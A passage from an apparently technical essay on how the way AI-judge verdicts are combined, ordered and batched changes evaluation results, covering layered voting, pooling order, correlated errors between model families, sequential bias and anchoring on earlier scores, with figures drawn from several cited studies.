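If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the majority verdict of a panel with an odd number of judges is the median of its votes. Majority rule therefore has the same weakness, as in Miller's example of voting districts. Nine judges in three groups of three might vote as follows.

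| Group | Votes | Group verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, no | yes |
| 2 | yes, yes, no | yes |
| 3 | no, no, no | no |

The layered verdict is yes by two groups to one, although only four of the nine judges voted yes. If the developer assigns judges to groups at random, four yes votes produce a yes verdict in 27 of 126 possible arrangements, or about 21 percent of the time. In larger panels, an even smaller share of yes votes can be enough. With 81 judges in nine groups of nine, 25 yes votes are enough if five groups have five each.

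Layering also makes mistakes more likely when the judges are independent and better than chance. If each of nine judges is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. A majority vote among three such groups is right 71.6 percent of the time, while a direct majority vote of all nine judges is right 73.3 percent of the time.

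The two procedures can give different results only when the vote splits five to four. Layering overturns 21 percent of these majorities, whether they are right or wrong. Correct five-to-four majorities occur in 25.1 percent of all votes and incorrect ones in 16.7 percent, so layering overturns more correct majorities than incorrect ones.

Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove the general result for two or more layers of groups of equal, odd size, with independent voters who are all right with the same probability. The direct vote is right more often than the layered vote if that probability is above one half and below one, and less often if it is below one half. This is because every pattern of right and wrong votes has a mirror image in which each voter does the opposite, and both procedures choose correctly in exactly one pattern of each pair.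 The direct vote chooses correctly in the pattern with more right votes. When voters are right more than half the time, that pattern is also the more probable one, so no layered vote can do better.

The loss grows with the number of layers, as the following results for judges who are right 60 percent of the time show.

| Judges | Layers | Layered vote | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Three groups of three | 71.6% | 73.3% |
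| 15 | Five groups of three | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| 27 | Nine groups of three | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| 27 | Three groups, each made of three groups of three | 80.3% | 85.5% |

Böttcher and Kernell prove that large two-layer panels lose the most accuracy when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each group. For a panel of 100, ten groups of ten is therefore close to the worst layout.

They also find that layered votes often do better than direct votes when ability and abstention differ between groups. An AI judge abstains in effect when it times out or returns an answer the software cannot read. If this happens often in the group with the best judges, a direct vote gives that group less influence, while a layered vote still gives it one full vote.

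### Raters first or criteria first

Many evaluations produce a table with a row for each rater and a column for each criterion. If the table is complete and the weights are fixed, ordinary means give the same overall score whether raters or criteria are combined first, a property called bisymmetry. With a median for the raters and a mean for the criteria, the two orders can give different scores.

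| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the software takes the median for each criterion and then averages the criteria, the output scores 2. If it averages each rater's scores and then takes the median of those averages, the output scores 5. The mean of all six scores is 4. With a pass mark of 3, the output would fail in the first order and pass in the second.

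Even if the median is used at every step, the result can depend on whether judges or criteria are combined first. Suppose three judges answer yes or no on three criteria. Judge 1 answers yes, yes, no, judge 2 answers yes, no, yes, and judge 3 answers no to everything. Combining each judge's answers first gives an overall yes, because two of the three judges find that most criteria are met. Combining the answers on each criterion first gives an overall no, because only the first criterion wins a majority of judges. This is related to the doctrinal paradox, but here no policy links the criteria.

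The order should depend on the median's purpose. Taking the median for each criterion guards against a single stray score, such as one from a rater who misread a question. Taking the median of the raters' totals guards against a rater who is unusually strict or lenient overall, and it preserves each rater's view of how strengths on one criterion go with weaknesses on another. In the table, two raters saw an output that was excellent in one respect and worthless in the other, and taking medians by criterion removes both tens.

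The benchmark *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines its judges' scores by taking the median. Language models interview simulated clients and write legal memos, and three AI judges score the results from 0 to 1. One headline score averages two components: the share of the case's facts that the memo covers, and the share of expected questions that the model asked. The published figures combine the judges' scores for each component before averaging the components. For instance, GPT-5.5's headline score of 0.707 is the average of its panel scores of 0.837 and 0.576.

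The researchers tested replacing the median with a mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. The average change ranged from 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the measure. On the two measures that relied most on case-specific legal judgment, more than half of the scores would have moved by over 0.05. Some of these changes to single consultations would cancel out in a model's average. But the models ranked fifth to seventh for legal reasoning are only 0.007 apart, so even a small remaining change could reorder them. For its headline scores, the check averages each judge's components first, the opposite order from the leaderboard. It compares the median with the mean and does not isolate the effect of order.

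The benchmark also changes how it combines scores depending on the model under test. A judge does not score models from its own vendor, and when only two judges remain, the software takes the mean of their scores. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the full panel returns 0.5. Without the most generous judge the result is 0.45, and without the strictest it is 0.7. The recusals guard against favouritism, but they mean that some adjacent models on the leaderboard were scored under different rules.

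Even simple averages depend on the order of averaging when scores are missing. If one rater gives 10 and 4 on two criteria, and another skips the first criterion and gives 0 on the second, averaging by criterion first gives 10 and 2, for an overall average of 6. Averaging by rater first gives 7 and 0, for an overall average of 3.5. A developer can avoid this by setting the weight of every criterion and rater in advance and collecting the missing scores, or by fitting a model that estimates them.

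### Pooling before or after new evidence

If new evidence arrives after evaluators have given probabilities, the developer can either combine those probabilities and update the result, or have each evaluator update first and then combine the updated probabilities. Suppose two evaluators estimate the probability that releasing a model would cause serious harm, and let *E* be the event that a security test breaks through the model's safeguards. The first evaluator gives *E* a probability of 0.8, and harm a probability of 0.9 if *E* happens. The second gives 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

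| Outcome | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and harm | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| *E* and no harm | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Not *E* | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The test then breaks through. If the evaluators update first, they report 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 0.50. If the developer averages first and then updates, the probability of harm is 0.37 divided by 0.50, or 0.74. Averaging first in effect weights the evaluators' updated probabilities by the probability each had given to the test breaking through, here 0.8 and 0.2.

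Geometric pooling gives the same answer both ways. It multiplies the evaluators' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a weight, and rescales the products to add up to 1:

$$p(\omega) \propto \prod_i p_i(\omega)^{\alpha_i}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

When evaluator *i* learns that *E* has happened, it divides all its probabilities within *E* by the same number, *pᵢ*(*E*). In the product, these divisors form one common factor, which the rescaling removes. Pooling first with equal weights turns the first two rows of the table into √(0.72 × 0.02) = 0.12 and √(0.08 × 0.18) = 0.12, so the probability of harm given *E* is 0.50. Updating first gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for both harm and no harm, so the probability is again 0.50.

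However, geometric pooling can change a probability that all the evaluators agree on. Suppose two evaluators both give *E* a probability of 0.5. One splits this into 0.49 for *E* with harm and 0.01 for *E* without harm, and the other does the reverse. The pooled values are 0.07 for each part of *E* and 0.5 for not *E*, so after rescaling *E* has a probability of 22 percent. If the developer had asked only whether *E* would happen, the same rule would have returned 50 percent. The result therefore depends on how finely the developer divides the outcomes, even though it doesn't depend on when the evidence arrives.

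Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the two orders should sometimes give different results. In one of his thought experiments, Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. They then learn that an outbreak has happened. After updating, Alice is certain that it is mild and Bob is certain that it is severe. Averaging these updated beliefs equally treats Alice and Bob as equally credible, but Alice had thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust her less. Averaging the original beliefs and then updating accounts for this and puts the chance of a mild outbreak at about 9 percent.

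In another of Yang's examples, two experts see the result of a medical test and put the patient's chance of being healthy at 90 and 80 percent. The figures alone don't show whether either expert would have answered differently after the opposite result. An expert who would have said 90 percent either way has learned nothing from the test. Pooling only the updated figures loses the information about whether each expert learned anything.

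Yang also proves that a rule whose result never depends on the order must always adopt the beliefs of one fixed expert if it respects unanimous preferences between actions and never lowers its valuation of an action unless at least one expert does. Geometric pooling avoids this because it does not respect unanimity. A weaker requirement, that the order should not matter when the experts agree on the probability of the evidence, leads to ordinary weighted averaging. In the security example, if both evaluators had given *E* a probability of 0.5, both orders would have returned 0.50.

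The 0.74 is therefore defensible if the evaluators' forecasts of the test were serious, since the first evaluator predicted the outcome better. But one test is a short track record, and the forecasts may be weak evidence of skill at judging harm. A language model that reads the test result also may not revise its estimate as its earlier probabilities require, so a developer has to calculate both answers from the same recorded probabilities to isolate the effect of the pooling order.

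### Shared errors and grouping by model family

The advantage of the direct vote depends on judges erring independently, and it can disappear if some of them are copies of one another. Suppose three of nine judges always give the same verdict, the other six are independent, and each judge is right 60 percent of the time.

| Procedure | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Direct vote of all nine | 66.9% |
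| Three groups, one copy in each | 67.7% |
| Three groups, all copies in the same group | 69.4% |
| Direct vote, with the copies counted as one judge | 71.0% |

Putting the copies in one group limits their influence and works better than the direct vote. Counting them once works even better because it removes the duplication without adding a layer. The case for grouping AI judges by model family (models from the same developer) depends on how closely those judges resemble copies.

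*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The study converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

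With *k* = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of questions. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The measure describes how much the average of the judges' errors varies. It does not mean that two judges could replace the panel, and it can't be used to predict how often the majority will be right.

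Shared errors lowered the panel's accuracy. It was right on 72.0 percent of the first set of questions, while a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors predicted about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent on that set and beat the panel on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such question, and all nine were right on another 290. Grouping the judges differently can't change the verdict on those 341 questions, so shared errors also reduce the number of cases in which layering matters.

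Sharing a developer was a poor guide to which judges erred together. The two pairs from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different developers, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60.

These figures can be used to estimate the effect of grouping by family, assuming that all nine judges err equally often, that the two same-family pairs correlate at 0.436 and that all other pairs correlate at 0.389. Averaging the nine directly is worth 2.18 independent votes, while averaging within each family and then across the seven families is worth 2.15. Grouping does slightly worse because it halves the weight of each judge in the two-member families, even though those judges are almost as informative as the others. The best weights would give a family of two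 about 1.86 times the weight of a family of one, which is much closer to the double weight it gets in a direct average than to the equal weight it gets under grouping. A layered vote would also need a tie-break, because a family of two has no majority when its members disagree.

Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family doesn't help either. In the study, this reduced the panel to seven judges and its effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. *JudgeMoE* (2026) reports a similar result for small models. Its chosen panel of three contains two versions of Google's Gemma, and a control panel required to include three different families was weaker.

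Family matters more when each family is a single model given different prompts. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) checked product descriptions with seven models from different families, each using three prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. By the same formula, seven models with one prompt each would be worth about 2.3, so the other 14 combinations added only about 0.3 of a vote. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one family with three prompts.

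That result favours choosing judges from several families, but it doesn't show that a layered vote would help. Since every family in the full panel has three members, averaging within families and then across them gives the same result as averaging all the judges directly. A majority of family majorities could differ from the direct majority, but Scarinci and colleagues used only the direct one. They mention giving less weight to redundant judges as a possible extension.

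Newer models from different companies seem to share errors at least as much as those from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent ones. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), five of the eight judges, all from different developers, agreed more with one another than with the other three. Such agreement is weaker evidence of shared errors than an error correlation is, because accurate judges also agree when they are right.

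Adding five open-weight models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The benefit of more independent errors therefore has to be weighed against the loss of accuracy. Grouping the judges by capability would go further than mixing them, because it would give the weaker group as much say as the stronger one.

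A developer could instead group the judges by their measured errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majorities in one dataset. This count doesn't subtract any correct majorities that the same removals would have made wrong. Average correlation can also be a misleading guide to grouping. When the researchers created a setting in which a subgroup of judges failed together, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but majority decisions became less reliable.

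Judges can be weighted instead of grouped. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model how each pair of judges tends to vote together. If these tendencies are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is a weighted vote, but if they depend on the true answer, the rule also has to consider which judges agree. In the paper's extreme case, every judge votes yes half the time regardless of the true answer, but most judges vote the same way, whether yes or no, when the true answer is yes, and their votes scatter when it is no. In a large panel, the true answer can then be inferred almost perfectly from the size of the majority, but not from which way the majority voted. Reducing each group to a single yes or no would discard much of the information about the majority's size.

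The method beat standard ones on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. Results were less encouraging in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where weights based on error correlations closed 20.6 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. More stable methods closed at most 11 percent of it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested two ways of using shared errors to pick the most reliable verdicts, and neither beat majority voting on any of eight factuality datasets.

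Grouping has a clearer use in the statistics of an evaluation. Ten judges voting on a hundred questions produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same question are not independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared tests that treated every vote as independent with tests that first combined the votes on each question. In up to 28 percent of comparisons, only the tests that treated votes as independent found a significant difference between two systems. The developer should therefore group votes by question before testing, whatever families the judges come from.

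## One judge scoring many items or seeing earlier scores

A single AI judge can give the same item different scores depending on what comes earlier in its context (the text the model processes before it answers). This differs from regrouping in the layered evaluations above, which can change the result without changing any score. It can happen when developers put many items into one prompt, as they often do to avoid paying for the same instructions repeatedly. It can also happen in the common practice of revising an output until it passes, if the judge sees the previous attempt's score.

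### The effect of the last verdict

In the research-proposal experiment described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6.4 points less likely to accept a proposal right after an acceptance than right after a rejection. Li and Ding found similar patterns in the other two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. To separate the influence of earlier verdicts from other causes of variation, they fitted a model of the chance that a judge accepts item *v* at position *j* of batch *t*:

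$$P(Y_{tj} = 1) = \sigma\big(\theta_v + u_t + \gamma F_j + \beta_1 Y_{t,j-1} + \dots + \beta_K Y_{t,j-K}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- θ*ᵥ* is the item's quality by the judge's own standard, which is the same in every batch.
- *Y*ₜ,ⱼ₋ₖ is 1 if the judge accepted the item *k* places earlier and 0 otherwise, and βₖ is the effect of that acceptance. *K* is the number of earlier verdicts that matter.
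- *F*ⱼ is 1 for the first item in a batch, which has no predecessor, and 0 for all the others, so γ is the effect of coming first.
- *u*ₜ is the judge's leniency in batch *t*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.

For Gemini, a statistical model that includes only the last verdict is enough, and that verdict's coefficient, β₁, is −0.529. A proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance after a rejection has a 37 percent chance after an acceptance. For Claude, β₁ is −1.055, and the chance falls to 26 percent if the other earlier verdicts are the same. Gemini's raw gap is smaller than the statistical model's estimate, partly because lenient batches contain long runs of acceptances, which offset some of the effect. Very strong and very weak proposals also reduce the raw gap, since the last verdict hardly changes their chances.

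Claude is most likely to accept the first item in a batch. For six equally good items, its fitted coefficients imply an acceptance rate of 91 percent for the first, 42 percent for the second and 51 to 54 percent for the rest. The second item does badly because it almost always follows an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini's leniency varies the most from batch to batch. A proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance in an average batch has a 75 percent chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25 percent chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

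Li and Ding tested their fitted models on 100 new batches without adjusting the models. For each judge, they predicted twelve frequencies, such as how often an acceptance came two places after a rejection. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell inside the 95 percent prediction intervals, which were at most 5.5 points wide. The other two were for pairs of GPT-5.4-mini verdicts two or three places apart. The new batches contained the same 30 proposals in new orders, so the test doesn't show how well the models would predict verdicts on new proposals.

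People who decide cases in sequence show a similar tendency. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. For pitches in the same place, baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, and the effect more than doubled near the edge of the strike zone. The judges and umpires may have expected streaks to end, or an average case may have looked worse to them after a good one. The evidence favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

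The direction of the effect varies between AI judges. In an early experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024, *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*) had models rate passages for relevance after a run of either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave lower ratings after the relevant passages. Llama 2 70B did the same in short batches but gave slightly higher ratings in the longest ones.

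### Why averaging finds the best item but can misjudge groups

The usual precaution is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. This works for finding the best item. With enough shuffles, the best item gets the highest acceptance rate, because every item has the same mix of positions and nearly the same mix of predecessors, and the chance of acceptance always rises with quality. Li and Ding prove this for judges influenced only by the last verdict, provided the top two items are far enough apart. The proof requires this gap because no item can follow itself, so each item has a slightly different mix of predecessors. With Gemini's β₁ and 30 items, a gap of 2.3 points between the top two acceptance rates is enough.

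Averaging can fail when a developer compares two groups of items, such as the outputs of two prompting methods. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of its items' θ. Because σ is nonlinear, the group with the higher average θ can have the lower average acceptance rate. The following example leaves out position, batch and memory effects.

| Group | Qualities (θ) | Average θ | Chances of acceptance | Average chance |
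|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | −1.77 and 0.77 | −0.5 | 14.6% and 68.4% | 41.5% |
| Uniform | −0.61 and −0.39 | −0.5 | 35.2% and 40.4% | 37.8% |

The groups have the same average quality, but the varied one appears 3.7 percentage points better. If the judge were more lenient and every θ rose by 1, the varied group would appear 3.7 percentage points worse, at 58.5 percent against 62.2 percent. The bias comes from the curve, so it arises even for a judge with no memory. Earlier verdicts and batch leniency move items along the curve, which changes the size of the bias, and shuffling cannot remove it.

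Collecting more batches makes the problem worse. The false gap stays the same while the random error shrinks, so a significance test becomes more likely to detect a difference that doesn't exist. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average and the spreads shown in the table. A test that should raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 18.1 percent of the time with 30 batches and 54.9 percent with 150.

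Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to know. The acceptance rate correctly shows which method gets more outputs past this particular judge, and by that standard the varied group is ahead. Average θ is the better measure of typical quality on a scale that does not shift with the judge's strictness.

### Balanced orders and model-based estimates

A Williams square is a set of orders that balances positions and predecessors exactly instead of leaving them to chance. For four items it takes four batches:

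| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | a | b | d | c |
| Batch 2 | b | c | a | d |
| Batch 3 | c | d | b | a |
| Batch 4 | d | a | c | b |

In a balanced Latin square, each item appears once in every position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. Such a square exists for any even number of items and needs as many batches as there are items. Li and Ding randomly assign the items to the square's letters, and do so again for each additional square.

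The benefit of a Williams square depends on how uneven the positions are. In simulations with six items and a judge that behaved like Claude, the square raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 percentage points with six batches, 2.0 with twelve and 3.1 with eighteen. It made no detectable difference for a judge like Gemini, whose acceptance rate is almost the same in every position. The benefit also shrinks as batches get longer, because most of the unevenness is in the first position. The square does not correct group comparisons. With 150 batches, averaging ranked the more varied of two equal groups first 98.5 percent of the time with Williams squares and 98.1 percent with ordinary shuffling.

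The alternative is to shuffle as usual, fit the full model and compare the groups' average θ. In the simulation with equal groups, a standard test based on the fitted model gave 3.8 to 5.5 percent false alarms. Because the model is only approximate, Li and Ding prefer a bootstrap in practice, which refits the model to randomly resampled batches. That test needs more data, giving 18.2 percent false alarms with 30 batches and 6.0 to 8.2 percent with more. In simulations where the judge remembered three verdicts but the fitted model included only one, the method still gave only 5.5 percent false alarms with 150 batches, compared with 70.5 percent for averaging.

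Li and Ding then applied both methods to real data. Two statistical techniques had each proposed links between technical terms, and people had found one technique's links more meaningful. The three AI judges assessed 15 links found only by the first technique and 15 found only by the second, in 160 shuffled batches. Positive numbers mean that the AI judges favoured the technique people had preferred.

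| Judge | Difference in acceptance rate | Conclusion | Difference in average θ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | Agrees with people | +2.30 | Agrees with people |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | Inconclusive | +1.16 | Agrees with people |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | Contradicts people | −0.18 | Inconclusive |

The example shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that the fitted model is right. It is only one comparison, and the human assessment comes from a paper that Li co-wrote to introduce the preferred technique. The judges were also unanimous about many of the links, including 60 percent in Gemini's case. A link that a judge always accepts could have any sufficiently high θ, so its estimate depends heavily on the statistical assumptions that keep it finite.

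### Changing the other items in the batch

Every batch in the proposal experiment contained all 30 proposals, so the experiment could not show how the other items in a batch affect the judgment of an item. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this by assigning the same 2,000 items to new random batches of 25. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether comments were harmful, whether students' short answers were correct and how many stars a review deserved.

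New batches changed 11 to 22 percent of the decisions about harm and student answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4 percent, so ordinary sensitivity to small prompt changes does not explain most of the effect. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6 to 15 percent of decisions. On the easier task of deciding whether a review deserved at least four stars, only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions changed.

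The problem hardly showed up in the judge's accuracy. The researchers measured how reliably the judge scored a positive item above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and batching changed this by between −0.033 and +0.010. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in such a measure, and even a small influence on scores can change many decisions near the pass mark. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, if half the items pass and the batch accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in scores, scoring the same items in two different batches leads to different decisions on 4.5 percent of them.

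In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026), judging studies in batches of 20 instead of one at a time changed 5.6 to 26.7 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 1.3 to 14.0 percent of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the literature review. An overall score can mislead about the effect of such changes. In one review, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46 on a measure that gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, even though 85 decisions went from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right.

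A judge's decision on one item in a batch depends on both the texts of the other items and its verdicts on them. Xie and Alanwar stopped a judge just before it gave a verdict and replaced part of what it had already processed. Swapping in verdicts from another batch changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions, and swapping in that batch's texts changed 9 to 26 percent. Li and Ding's model has no term for the other items' texts, so it may miss part of the effect when batches contain different items.

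Judging the same batch in several orders only partly helps. A majority vote over nine orders took nine times as many runs and still left 52 to 60 percent of the differences in decisions between two random batches, partly because reordering doesn't change which items share the prompt. Even with only five items per prompt, 9 to 16 percent of decisions differed from those the judge made when it saw each item alone.

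A judge's verdicts are not independent even when it scores one item per turn in a conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) gave 12 models between 5 and 50 earlier questions and answers before the test item. The most common verdict over ten repeats differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3 percent of cases. The shift was more than twice as large for items on which the model's verdicts already varied, and about as large after 5 turns as after 50. Starting a new conversation every 50 items would therefore do little to reduce the shift.

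Judging each item in its own prompt prevents the other items from influencing its score, and it need not cost much more. Many providers charge less for the opening text of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and each item takes 300. In a batch of 25, each item costs as much as 380 input tokens, which is its own 300 plus 80 for its share of the instructions. Judged alone, an item costs as much as 2,300 tokens at full price, but only 500 if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused instructions.

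A verdict on an item judged alone is not necessarily more accurate than one reached in a batch. Xie and Alanwar compared each item's isolated verdict with its majority verdict from 15 random batches, and the two disagreed on 8.4 to 17.8 percent of items. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label on more than half of these items. Comparing items may also help a judge apply a vague standard, and a funder with a fixed budget has to compare proposals. In those cases the developer can keep the batches and estimate the order effects instead of removing them.

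### Showing the judge an earlier score

An item's history can influence a judge even when the judge sees no other items. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. They used three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a score from a supposed earlier evaluation. They drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99 and never changed the text.

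Of the 192,000 calls attempted, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third version of the prompt with the first. The standardised change, Cohen's *d*, is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Standardised change | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.40 |
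| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.19 |

The score fell for every judge, although the fall for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance, as could the increases in the last two pass rates. Llama-3.2-3B's scores moved the most relative to their spread, but few of them crossed the pass mark, so a large standardised change did not always affect many decisions.

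In a revision loop, this kind of dependence can turn one unlucky score into a lasting disadvantage. Suppose a text has a 50 percent chance of passing each time a judge scores it without seeing earlier scores. Its chance of passing within two attempts is 75 percent. If the first failure lowers its chance on the second attempt by 22 percentage points, to 28 percent, the total falls to 64 percent, even though the text is the same.

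Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62 percent of these errors when it did not see the old label and 11.26 percent when it did. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for these messages, its accuracy fell from 76.26 to 68.49 percent. It switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had labelled correctly without it.

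Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. On one summarisation task, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 when it included a warning to ignore earlier scores. The warning worked better on the 219 correctly labelled messages, where the estimated loss of accuracy fell to zero, give or take about five points, but 7 of the 163 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly still received the false label. Even with the warning, showing the old label lowered the correction rate on the classifier's original errors from 29.73 percent to 22.52 percent.

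The experiment used only earlier scores below the pass mark, so it doesn't show that judges drift towards whatever number they see. A high score might not raise later ones. The third prompt also added an attempt number, which may have caused part of the change. And because there were only 20 texts, all of moderate to good quality, the thousands of repeated calls provide little evidence about how other texts would be scored.

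### When an earlier score is useful information

It can be reasonable for a judge to take an earlier score into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores, but the prompt presented them as real, and a careful human grader might also hesitate to pass a text that a colleague had failed. The researchers note that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. But a grader who treated the score as evidence would react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the chance of a grade starting with a 4 was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On the summarisation task, however, lower earlier scores did lead to lower grades.

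If two evaluators score the same unchanged output and err independently, both scores contain useful information. With scores *x*₁ and *x*₂ and error variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the most precise unbiased weighted average is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/v_1 + x_2/v_2}{1/v_1 + 1/v_2}$$

If two evaluators work separately, software can average their scores afterwards, and the order of the scores makes no difference. If the second evaluator sees the first score, the average can count that score twice. Suppose the first evaluator gives a 2, the second would independently give a 4, and both are equally reliable. The correct average is 3. If the second evaluator moves halfway towards the 2 and reports a 3, the average becomes 2.5, which gives the first score three quarters of the weight. When both scores come from the same AI model, the earlier score adds less information, because the model probably repeats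 many of its errors.

Discarding earlier scores altogether creates a different problem, because a text can then pass by being resubmitted unchanged. If each verdict is independent and the text has an even chance of passing each time, it has a 97 percent chance of passing within five attempts. Earlier failures should therefore count, but the judge does not have to see them. The software can average all the scores for the same version or limit the number of attempts.

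After a real revision, the old score describes the previous version, and the judge can assess the new one directly. A list of the faults found in the previous version is more useful than the old score, because the judge can check whether each fault remains. The list may also distract the judge from new faults, so a developer could collect an independent score before showing the list.

Seeing a score given to a different output can help a judge apply the scale. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question and measured accuracy as how often the best answer scored highest. Showing the judge one scored answer to a different question as a reference raised accuracy from 71.7 percent to between 72.4 and 73.8 percent, depending on the type of reference. The gain is small compared with the statistical uncertainty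 of about two points. It also disappeared when they averaged eight scores per answer, which raised accuracy to about 81.5 percent with or without a reference.

All four answers to a question shared the same reference, so the order in which the judge scored them gave none an advantage. The choice of reference can still affect the scores, much as the choice of baseline affects a pairwise ranking. A developer who uses a reference should keep it fixed for all the outputs being compared, and repeat part of the evaluation with another reference to see whether the ranking changes.

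## Panels whose members hear one another in turn

When several evaluators judge the same output one after another, each can take the earlier verdicts into account. This may make an individual verdict more accurate but the panel less accurate, because a verdict that merely follows earlier ones adds no information. The first few members can then determine the panel's result.

### Information cascades

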